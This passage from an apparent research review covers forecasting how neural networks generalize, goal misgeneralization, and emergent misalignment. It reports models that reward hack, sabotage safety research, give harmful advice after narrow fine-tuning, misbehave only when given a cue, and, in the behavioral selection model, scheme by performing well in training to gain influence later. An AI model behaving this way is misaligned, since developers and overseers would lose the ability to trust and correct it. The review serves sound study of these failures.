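The 18 networks in the third cluster can't have relied on the first symbol alone during training, because that heuristic would score only about 75%. It is right on all the familiar strings whose answer is yes, but on only half of those whose answer is no. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks learned the heuristic early and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. They would then work like the cow classifier that ignores the background only in fields.

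The evidence for this is indirect. Weight decay tends to remove circuits that no longer improve accuracy, and all 18 came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without it. One-layer networks that ended up counting had also often gone through a period when their OOD answers seemed to match the heuristic.

But the researchers did not locate a suppressed circuit, and a simpler explanation is possible. Suppose a network answers yes only if the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket. This rule is right on every familiar string. In the OOD test the counts are always equal, so the first bracket alone decides the answer, with no need for suppression. Both explanations predict the same answers throughout the experiment, so only further work on the networks' internals could tell them apart.

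### Reading the rule from attention

Li and colleagues forecast each network's rule by examining its attention heads while it read familiar strings. The network answers at a marker after the last bracket, where each head divides its attention among the positions in the string. In `()))`, the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones at the third and fourth positions. A head that gives 0.4 of its attention to each of these positions and 0.1 to each of the others distinguishes positions that break the nesting rule from those that don't.

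The researchers call a head hierarchical if it makes this separation, in either direction, on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They expected hierarchical heads to be a sign of nesting, because counting doesn't require a network to track where the rule breaks. Of the two- and three-layer networks with a hierarchical head, 96% answered no to more than half of the OOD strings. However, 32% of the two- and three-layer networks that answered no this often had no hierarchical head.

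An appendix to the revised paper tests forecasts on networks held out from the fitting. It evaluates the forecasts by AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen nesting network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three nesting networks score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two others score 0.5 and 0.2, the nesting network scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.83.

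| Information used for the forecast | Networks with familiar training settings | Networks with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A forecaster who has already tested networks with the same depth and weight decay would do better to rely on those results than on attention. Examining attention helps when the settings are new. It also helps when the same settings produce both kinds of network, because those with hierarchical heads generally followed nesting more closely.

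The general statistics, such as how much attention falls near the end of the string, can be computed without knowing what nesting is, yet they worked about as well as the hierarchical heads. However, researchers have to fit these statistics to networks whose OOD behaviour is already known, whereas they came up with hierarchical heads by thinking about what the rule requires.

They repeated the test on 79 networks trained to turn statements into questions, using the task of Qin and colleagues. These networks differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings could not predict the outcome. Here the sign was an attention head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary verb just before the network wrote the question. This sign predicted the outcome with an AUC-ROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general statistics.

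Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% followed the grammatical rule. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 networks did, so finding the head should make a forecaster only slightly more confident that a network will follow the rule. The head's absence is more informative, because only about 40% of the 20 networks without one followed the rule.

### Heads that work against the rule they predict

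Hierarchical heads might predict nesting because they implement it. To test this, Li and colleagues made the heads attend equally to all earlier positions, then retested the networks on out-of-distribution strings.

The result depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the positions that break the nesting rule. Networks with these heads followed nesting less after the ablation, as expected if the heads help carry out the rule. Sign-matching heads attend to those positions only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend to the remaining positions. Networks with sign-matching heads followed nesting more closely after the ablation, so these heads had been suppressing the rule, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

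This finding applies only to heads that the researchers classified by their behaviour on OOD strings, which a forecaster would not have seen. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on OOD ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The heads that a forecaster could identify in advance were therefore mostly not working against the rule.

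Some heads in the question-forming networks help predict whether a network will follow the grammatical rule. Ablating them changed average OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the networks still made no mistakes on familiar sentences. At least by this test, the heads neither cause the networks to follow the rule nor prevent them from following it.

Ablation on familiar inputs would also have been a poor guide to which heads matter on unfamiliar ones. In the bracket networks, it reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and OOD strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits make up for the damage on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. A head could therefore matter a lot on unfamiliar strings even if disabling it changes nothing on familiar ones.

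### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Huang and colleagues try to predict whether a language model's answer to a question is correct. They first look for a causal variable, an intermediate result that the model computes on the way to its answer. For example, when the model names the country a city is in, the variable is the country. They use a search procedure with activation patching to find the part of the model's activity that holds this variable.

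One method, counterfactual simulation, tests how firmly the model has computed a variable, such as the country a city is in. Suppose the model answers "Japan" when asked about Osaka in an unfamiliar format. Researchers copy the country variable from this run into runs about other cities in a familiar format, which the model normally gets right. If the answers change to "Japan" in 15 runs out of 16, the score is 0.94 and the original answer is probably correct. If they change in only six, the score is 0.38. The model may then have reached its answer in some other way, and the method predicts an error.

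The other method, value probing, needs no extra runs. It trains a probe to identify the variable's value, here the country, from the same part of the model's activity. The forecast is the probe's confidence, which is low when the activity lies between the patterns for two countries.

The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks. The model had to pick the name that a sentence mentions only once, judge whether a price falls within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. Each task had two out-of-distribution versions, which changed something that should not affect the answer, such as the currency or the language of the names.

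Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of the ten out-of-distribution settings and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. With names in Chinese, it scored 0.997, while the model's confidence scored at most 0.77. In another test, the prompt gave two example cities before asking about a third. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. When they came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence scored 0.74, but simulation still scored 0.93. Value probing usually did worse than simulation.

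Huang and colleagues chose changes that made the model less accurate, so the average gain doesn't show what to expect from an arbitrary change. Their test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, although the model got 96% right on longer Harry Potter passages. For every 1,000 answers on those passages, a forecaster who caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers would flag 32 errors and 192 correct answers. A large majority of flags can therefore be false alarms even when the AUC-ROC is good.

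Predicting whether a model will be correct is also less informative than predicting which strategy it will use. Pang and Wang's model could solve short problems by reasoning or by guessing, and a forecast of "correct" would not distinguish the two. A forecast of "wrong" doesn't show which wrong answer the model will give. Counterfactual simulation may also wrongly predict an error when a model switches to a different method that works, because the simulation checks only for the method found on familiar inputs.

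### Does a forecasting signal have to be a cause?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. The best reason to agree is that probes can learn shortcuts too, including features the model doesn't use. In the task with repeated names, a probe on the last position of the prompt scored 0.82 on familiar prompts but 0.44, worse than guessing, on rephrased ones. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Changing many of the features that a deception probe relied on altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

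*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) supports the causal view. It argues that measures based only on the similarity of activity patterns can't distinguish networks whose circuits will keep working on new inputs from those whose circuits won't, and proposes comparing the circuits themselves. Causal analysis can also suggest where to look for failures. Li and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and others (2026), who inspected a model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it would fail, and built a "visual illusion" to test the idea.

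The opposing argument is that a forecaster needs to know what will happen, and a side effect of training can indicate that as well as a cause can. The question-forming heads are the clearest example. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports something similar in language models, where general patterns of activity help detect false statements across many subjects, but changing them affects the model's behaviour less than changing subject-specific patterns does. The general patterns may be more useful to someone who only wants a warning.

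Parts of a model that strongly affect its answers can still be poor predictors of its errors, as Huang and colleagues found in the model's early layers. They suggest that the model computes these parts easily whether or not its final answer is right. For instance, the model might represent the name "Osaka" perfectly and still give the wrong country.

The two studies disagree partly because they forecast different things. Li and colleagues compare networks with one another and measure their signal only on familiar strings, so a change of input can't distort it. Huang and colleagues compare questions put to a single model and measure its activity on the unfamiliar question. The link between that activity and correct answers in training must still hold there, which is a good reason to prefer features the model depends on. Their method also can't produce a forecast until someone has asked the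 question, whereas a hierarchical head allows one before any unfamiliar input exists.

### Larger models and larger changes

The bracket study needed hundreds of networks and two known rules. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder in larger models, where single attention heads matter less and nobody has a full list of possible rules. Huang and colleagues' methods need only one model. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested them on two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and judged whether they were correct, and the researchers tried to predict when those judgments were right.

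The table gives the average AUC-ROC. For a new language, the researchers fitted each method to programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on another of the three. For a new benchmark, they fitted it to competition problems and tested it on practical programming tasks.

| Method | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | Qwen, new benchmark | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
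| Model's own confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The causal methods were more robust than the ordinary probe when Qwen's programs changed language, but they had no significant advantage for gpt-oss. On the new benchmark, all three trained methods did worse than guessing for Qwen. Value probing matched simulation for Qwen, so the extra runs did not improve the forecasts on this task.

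Campos and colleagues also found that a causal feature can control a model's verdict without helping to predict whether that verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the verdict variable from one run to another changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. But reading that variable predicted whether the verdict was right no better than reading randomly chosen parts of the model's activity.

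Much of the methods' success came from predicting how difficult each problem was. When one program for a problem had received a right verdict and another a wrong one, the trained methods could identify the right verdict only about 62% of the time for Qwen in a new language. A forecaster could use them to decide which problems need checking, but not to choose between two solutions to the same problem.

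Ordinary probes have had mixed results elsewhere. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to judge the reliability of answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They scored each method on how well it ranked the answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On short answers by Llama, the probability the model gave its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. A good probe scored 0.63 on familiar data, but only 0.26 to 0.46 on unfamiliar data. Only one of 11 methods beat the model's own probability in any test on unfamiliar data, with a score of 0.59.

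The probes were underspecified, like the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained. Two versions of one probe both scored 0.63 on familiar data. After training on several datasets from a different task, one scored 0.16 and the other −0.27. The model still contained information about correctness, since new probes trained on the new data worked well. But the relationship between the model's activity and correctness had changed, and the familiar data would not have revealed this.

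How well a probe works on new inputs depends on how they differ from its training data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for true medical statements still worked on new writing styles and specialties, but their AUC-ROC fell by 0.12 to 0.21 on statements from a new collection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini perform poorly on long inputs and conversations of several turns. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained probes to detect when a model mixes up facts in its prompt. When the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the number of competing facts changed, the probes still beat the model's own confidence by an average of 0.10 across six models, without retraining.

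However, a fair test compares a probe with the model's logits as well as its answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that answered "yes" to everything, although its logits for "yes" were reliably higher when "yes" was correct. Moving the threshold for answering "yes" raised its accuracy to 81%. A probe compared only with the model's original answers would have seemed to uncover hidden knowledge that was already visible in the logits.

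Some newer work forecasts behaviour instead of correctness. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses probes that read a model's activity partway through a response and estimate the probability that the model will later behave in a particular way, such as refusing. The probes were more than 70% accurate in 20 of 24 settings, and reached 91% for refusals. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how common each behaviour was, because always predicting the most common outcome can also be accurate.

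The competition in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to requiring entrants to identify a model's strategy. Entrants get a model that has correctly solved an olympiad mathematics problem and must predict whether it would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe was barely distinguishable from chance.

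## Experiments on competing goals and values in trained models

Two networks can be equally good at navigating a maze and still head for different places in it. Earlier sections dealt with uncertainty about how a network carries out a task, but there is similar uncertainty about which goal it pursues. If all the behavior rewarded in training also serves another goal, the network may learn that goal instead, and its training score will be the same either way.

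### Agents that kept their skills but missed the goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate this failure experimentally. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on video games with automatically generated levels. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

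The number of coins an agent collects is a poor measure of whether it seeks them, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into some. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Without the baseline, a reader might conclude from the 59% that the agent wanted the coin more often than not.

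Langosco and colleagues expected more varied training to improve the agents' behaviour, and placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels improved it greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent pursue coins anywhere.

Agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents still did this when training varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, unless that region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore not a general rule for how much variety in training is enough.

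In another maze, agents trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They went to the gem in 89% of 102 tests, so they had learned the colour rather than the shape. In a game with keys and chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A forecaster could have guessed this from the training levels, where picking up a key was nearly always worthwhile.

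Even a clear failure leaves some doubt about the agent's goal. An agent that runs to the end of the level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall there, and only further tests gave evidence favouring moving right. Each agent also had an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and the two learned different substitutes for the coin. Inferring an agent's goal from its critic could therefore lead to wrong predictions about its moves.

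### Cheese or corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these maze agents, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area at the top right. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the researchers tried to predict which. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be that accurate.

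The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Peli, one of the team, published the weights:

P(cheese) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

Here a is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, b is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and c is the straight-line distance between the same two points as b. The formula was right in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it, making a little over a third fewer errors than always predicting "cheese".

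The size of the weights suggests that the researchers first rescaled the distances. If 0 means the average distance and 1 means one standard deviation above it, the network has a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in a maze where every distance is average. This chance falls to 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner and the other distances stay the same.

This is a strategy-choice model because it predicts the probability of each strategy from features of the problem, as Siegler and Shipley's ASCM does for 24 + 3. ASCM's strengths come from the child's past successes, while these weights come from the network's choices in the test mazes. A forecaster therefore has to observe the network in unfamiliar mazes before predicting its choices in similar ones.

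Peli's interpretation would connect the weights to training. During training, moves towards the cheese earned reward only when the cheese was close to the corner, and usually close to the agent too. On this reading, the more a new maze resembles those conditions, the more likely the network is to go for the cheese. This resembles ASCM's records for problems that share a feature. In data plotted by monte m, the network always found cheese inside the training area, and its success outside that area varied nonlinearly with distance.

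The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner had the largest weight in the formula. This contradicts a natural guess described in the original online write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, that only the length of the path should matter, since a standard reinforcement learning agent values reward less the longer it takes to reach. The evidence that the straight-line distance from the agent to the cheese also matters is weaker, because this distance is highly correlated with the number of steps and leaving it out made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 runs. The researchers also chose the features after watching videos of the network, so the regression confirms patterns they had already noticed.

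They had better evidence that the network contains a separate mechanism for seeking cheese. Of the 128 channels (grids of activations) about halfway through the network, 11 track where the cheese is. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to another part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the agent more effectively, so the 11 channels are not the whole mechanism.

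### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can also learn more general behaviour than their training examples seem to require. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code. Each request was paired with an answer that had security flaws and no warning about them. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, a result known as emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

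The training examples fit at least two rules. One is to write insecure code when asked for code, and the other is to act maliciously whatever the request. Any question unrelated to code can help distinguish them, because only the second rule predicts a malicious answer. The network appears to have learned some of this broader rule, although nothing in the data required it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model broadly misaligned. A reward carries far less information than a written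 example, which suggests that training can easily bring out the broad behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers varies a lot with the model and data. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent.

### Personas as strategies

To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into features that are each active only occasionally. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased the most, and tested which ones affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned,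 and subtracting it from the activity of the fine-tuned models made them less misaligned. Several other important features concern sarcasm.

They conclude that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including malicious ones. A malicious persona makes insecure code more probable, so training on such code strengthens the persona, which then affects other answers. Each persona is in effect a strategy. This explanation fits the reasoning models' written thoughts, which sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" or some other character after training on wrong answers.

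Persona features can also give early warning of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature also separated every aligned model the researchers examined from every misaligned one. But they had found the feature by looking at models known to be misaligned, which is easier than detecting a kind of misbehaviour nobody has seen yet.

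Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose an explanation of emergent misalignment that doesn't rely on personas. A model stores its features in overlapping directions, so strengthening one also strengthens its neighbours, some of which may be harmful. On this account, a forecaster should look for harmful features close to the trained one, whether or not they fit the same character.

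Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by making a model forget its safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where they trained models on chemistry answers written by people. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted ones caused more. But Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as from one that had, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

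It is still puzzling that a model doesn't learn the narrow rule, which fits the training examples just as well. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work by Soligo and others found that the general solution is easier to reach and more stable. Zhang's group tried to reach a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, which control how much the weights change at each step. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but was clearly less misaligned on other subjects, and found none. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but someone forecasting the result of similar training should expect misalignment to spread to other subjects unless there is a specific reason it wouldn't.

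After fine-tuning, the model's answers were more harmful on some test questions than on others, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict which ones. They recorded the model's activity as it read each question before fine-tuning, and used it to predict how harmful the answers would be afterwards. The activity explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. They had to fit the predictor to answers from the fine-tuned model, so the method can extend a test to new questions but can't replace testing the fine-tuned model.

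### Misalignment that needs a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. In one dataset, recipes with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other recipes were safe. GPT-4o trained with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" were misaligned.

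For the insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, though the questions were not about code.

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Diluting the bad data removed almost all the misalignment that an ordinary test would find, but left much of the misalignment that appeared when the cue was present. This resembles the cow classifier that suppresses its background heuristic only in fields. Most answers were harmless even with the cue, so it made misalignment more likely without guaranteeing it, just as the features of a problem changed how likely Siegler's children were to use a given strategy.

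Training on a larger share of insecure code led to more misalignment on average, but on some questions the misalignment rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six copies of the model at three of the mixtures and found that chance did not explain the peaks.

Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 harmless conversations, and their models also passed the standard test but still gave misaligned answers when given the Python cue. Wang and colleagues didn't test with such a cue, so we can't tell whether their retraining removed the broad strategy or only confined it to certain contexts.

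### Whether learned cheating spreads

Models often learn to exploit mistakes in how their work is scored, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model might make a program stop before the tests run. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented this broader misalignment, although the model still cheated.

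The prompt plausibly matters because it makes cheating consistent with a persona that does what it's told, and not only with one that breaks rules. Training rewards the same actions with or without the prompt, so someone who knew only which actions were rewarded could not predict the difference.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and told it how. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. They also became more misaligned in tests of other situations, such as one where the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

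The researchers then tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, even though the idea had worked in a prompt and similar documents had changed models' apparent beliefs before. On a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

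Part of this gap comes from a blackmail test on which the documents raised misalignment before any cheating, but the conclusion holds without that test. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, which the model didn't already connect with it, did produce those views in models that learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. Forecasts based on asking the model about its beliefs would have been wrong in one case and right in the other.

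Inoculation prompting is not fully predictable. Another replication, which Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit. Anthropic reports that it is hard to tell in advance which prompts will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could become misaligned when a later prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning. This effect was smaller when the model had written its own training examples, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

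The harm from reward hacking also varies. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. The models became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

### Do measured values predict choices?

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to predict a model's behaviour from its priorities. Their method, LitmusValues, uses 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system must decide whether to report that another AI faked test results, even though reporting it would halt trials that are helping dying patients. A separate language model labelled each action with the values behind it, such as truthfulness or care, from a list of 16. When a model chooses an action, LitmusValues counts this as a win for the values behind that action over those behind the alternative.

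The wins determine an Elo rating for each value, as in chess. In the standard Elo system, the probability that value A beats value B is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a value's rating. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning. If we define the strength of a value as 10^(R/400), this is Siegler's rule again, with each value's chance equal to its share of the total strength. Like the strategy selection theory of Rieskamp and Otto, it ignores everything else about the problem.

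The priorities that models stated when asked directly were very different from those revealed by their choices. The correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. The revealed rankings were also more consistent across settings, such as health care and education, than the stated rankings were across wordings of the question. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

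Chiu and colleagues report that some values are associated with risky behaviour, such as deception or seeking power. Within the dilemmas, this is only partly a prediction, because the same choices count towards both measures. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the dilemmas, calculates a value ranking and a rate of risky choices separately, but from the same set of answers. If the dilemmas tend to pair care with deception, models that favour care will look deceptive. HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, is a better test, and Chiu and colleagues report that the values predict behaviour there too.

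A single ranking also hides the effect of context. On average over ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the action affected people than when it affected other AI systems, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower. The overall ranking could therefore be a poor predictor of how honest a model would be with another AI.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how far a forecaster can rely on developers' written descriptions of how their models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other, such as a request for an exciting story about 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. They scored how strongly each of 12 models favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

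Five of the models came from OpenAI, which had published a detailed specification for them. All five broke it or did something questionable on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly with one another. In many such cases the specification contradicted itself or was unclear. The judges were language models that agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, disagreement between models with the same specification is an easily measured sign that the specification won't be enough to predict what any of them will do.

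Where the specifications left room for interpretation, models from the same company tended to resemble each other. Claude models favoured ethical responsibility, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. On other values, such as social equity, the pattern was mixed.

### One goal or many drives?

Researchers disagree about what kind of description will predict the behavior of more capable models. In shard theory, training builds many drives, or shards, which become active in situations like those that strengthened them. Peli describes a network's decisions as made by coalitions of simple modules whose voting power depends on context. The results from the maze and from the Python and fishing cues fit this view well, since a small change of context alters what the model pursues.

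Peli accepts that a single goal might also explain the maze results. An agent might behave in much the same way if it gained a little on each turn from being near the corner, got a bonus for reaching the cheese, valued early rewards more than later ones and didn't know that the cheese ends the game. One difference is that an agent with several drives may change its priorities as it moves through a maze. The regression can't test this because it covers only one decision in each maze.

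A reader of Peli's analysis objected that the network is too weak to be good evidence about smarter agents. The reader predicted that as agents get better at finding cheese, describing them as pursuing cheese will become simpler and more accurate. This is an argument that agents will converge on a coherent goal, but it doesn't establish which one. *What goals will AIs have?* lists several candidates, including reward itself, things that correlated with reward in training, and versions of the goals the developers wrote down.

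Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that training behaviour alone can't settle which motivations an AI has. In their model, a motivation gains influence if the behaviour it leads to causes training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motivation gain influence about equally well. An AI may seek reward or something closely tied to it. It may have some long-term goal and perform well in training so as to gain influence later, which they call scheming. Or it may have a well-tuned combination of narrower drives, none of which is about training. If the reward is flawed, the motivation the developers intended gains less influence than any of these.

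They compare the forecast to updating a prior probability. Suppose a forecaster starts with 60% on the intended motivation, 30% on a bundle of drives and 10% on reward-seeking, and selection favours the intended motivation only a fifth as strongly as the other two. The probabilities become 23%, 58% and 19%. The bundle is still three times as likely as reward-seeking, because selection favours the two equally and any difference between them has to come from the prior.

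That prior might favor either a general motivation or narrow drives. A general motivation may be simpler to represent, and it still works in new training tasks where no existing drive applies, so each new task should strengthen it. But narrow drives are faster because they don't require the model to work out how its actions lead to reward, and they may be sufficient if developers use only a few types of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris note that today's models still behave much as their original training on text would suggest. Emergent misalignment supports this point if later training strengthens personas learned from that text.

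Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that could distinguish some of these motivations, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, while a model that wants influence after deployment should refuse so that the developers don't retrain it. But a model with the intended motivation should also refuse, so the test can expose reward-seeking but can't show that a model that refuses is safe.

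The behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which could favour coherence. A capable system might consider its conflicting drives and settle on something it can pursue consistently. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, calls this the most important omission. None of the experiments in this section tests directly for such reflection. The closest evidence comes from LitmusValues, where more capable models had more similar priorities for people and for AI systems (a correlation of 0.85 across ten models). This could mean priorities become more coherent with capability, but a model can rank its values consistently without working towards any one goal.

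### Failures that follow no goal

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that very capable models may fail mostly by being inconsistent. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes cancel out has an incoherence of 1.

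Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. This was not only because harder questions take longer, since long attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than short ones, although about equally accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

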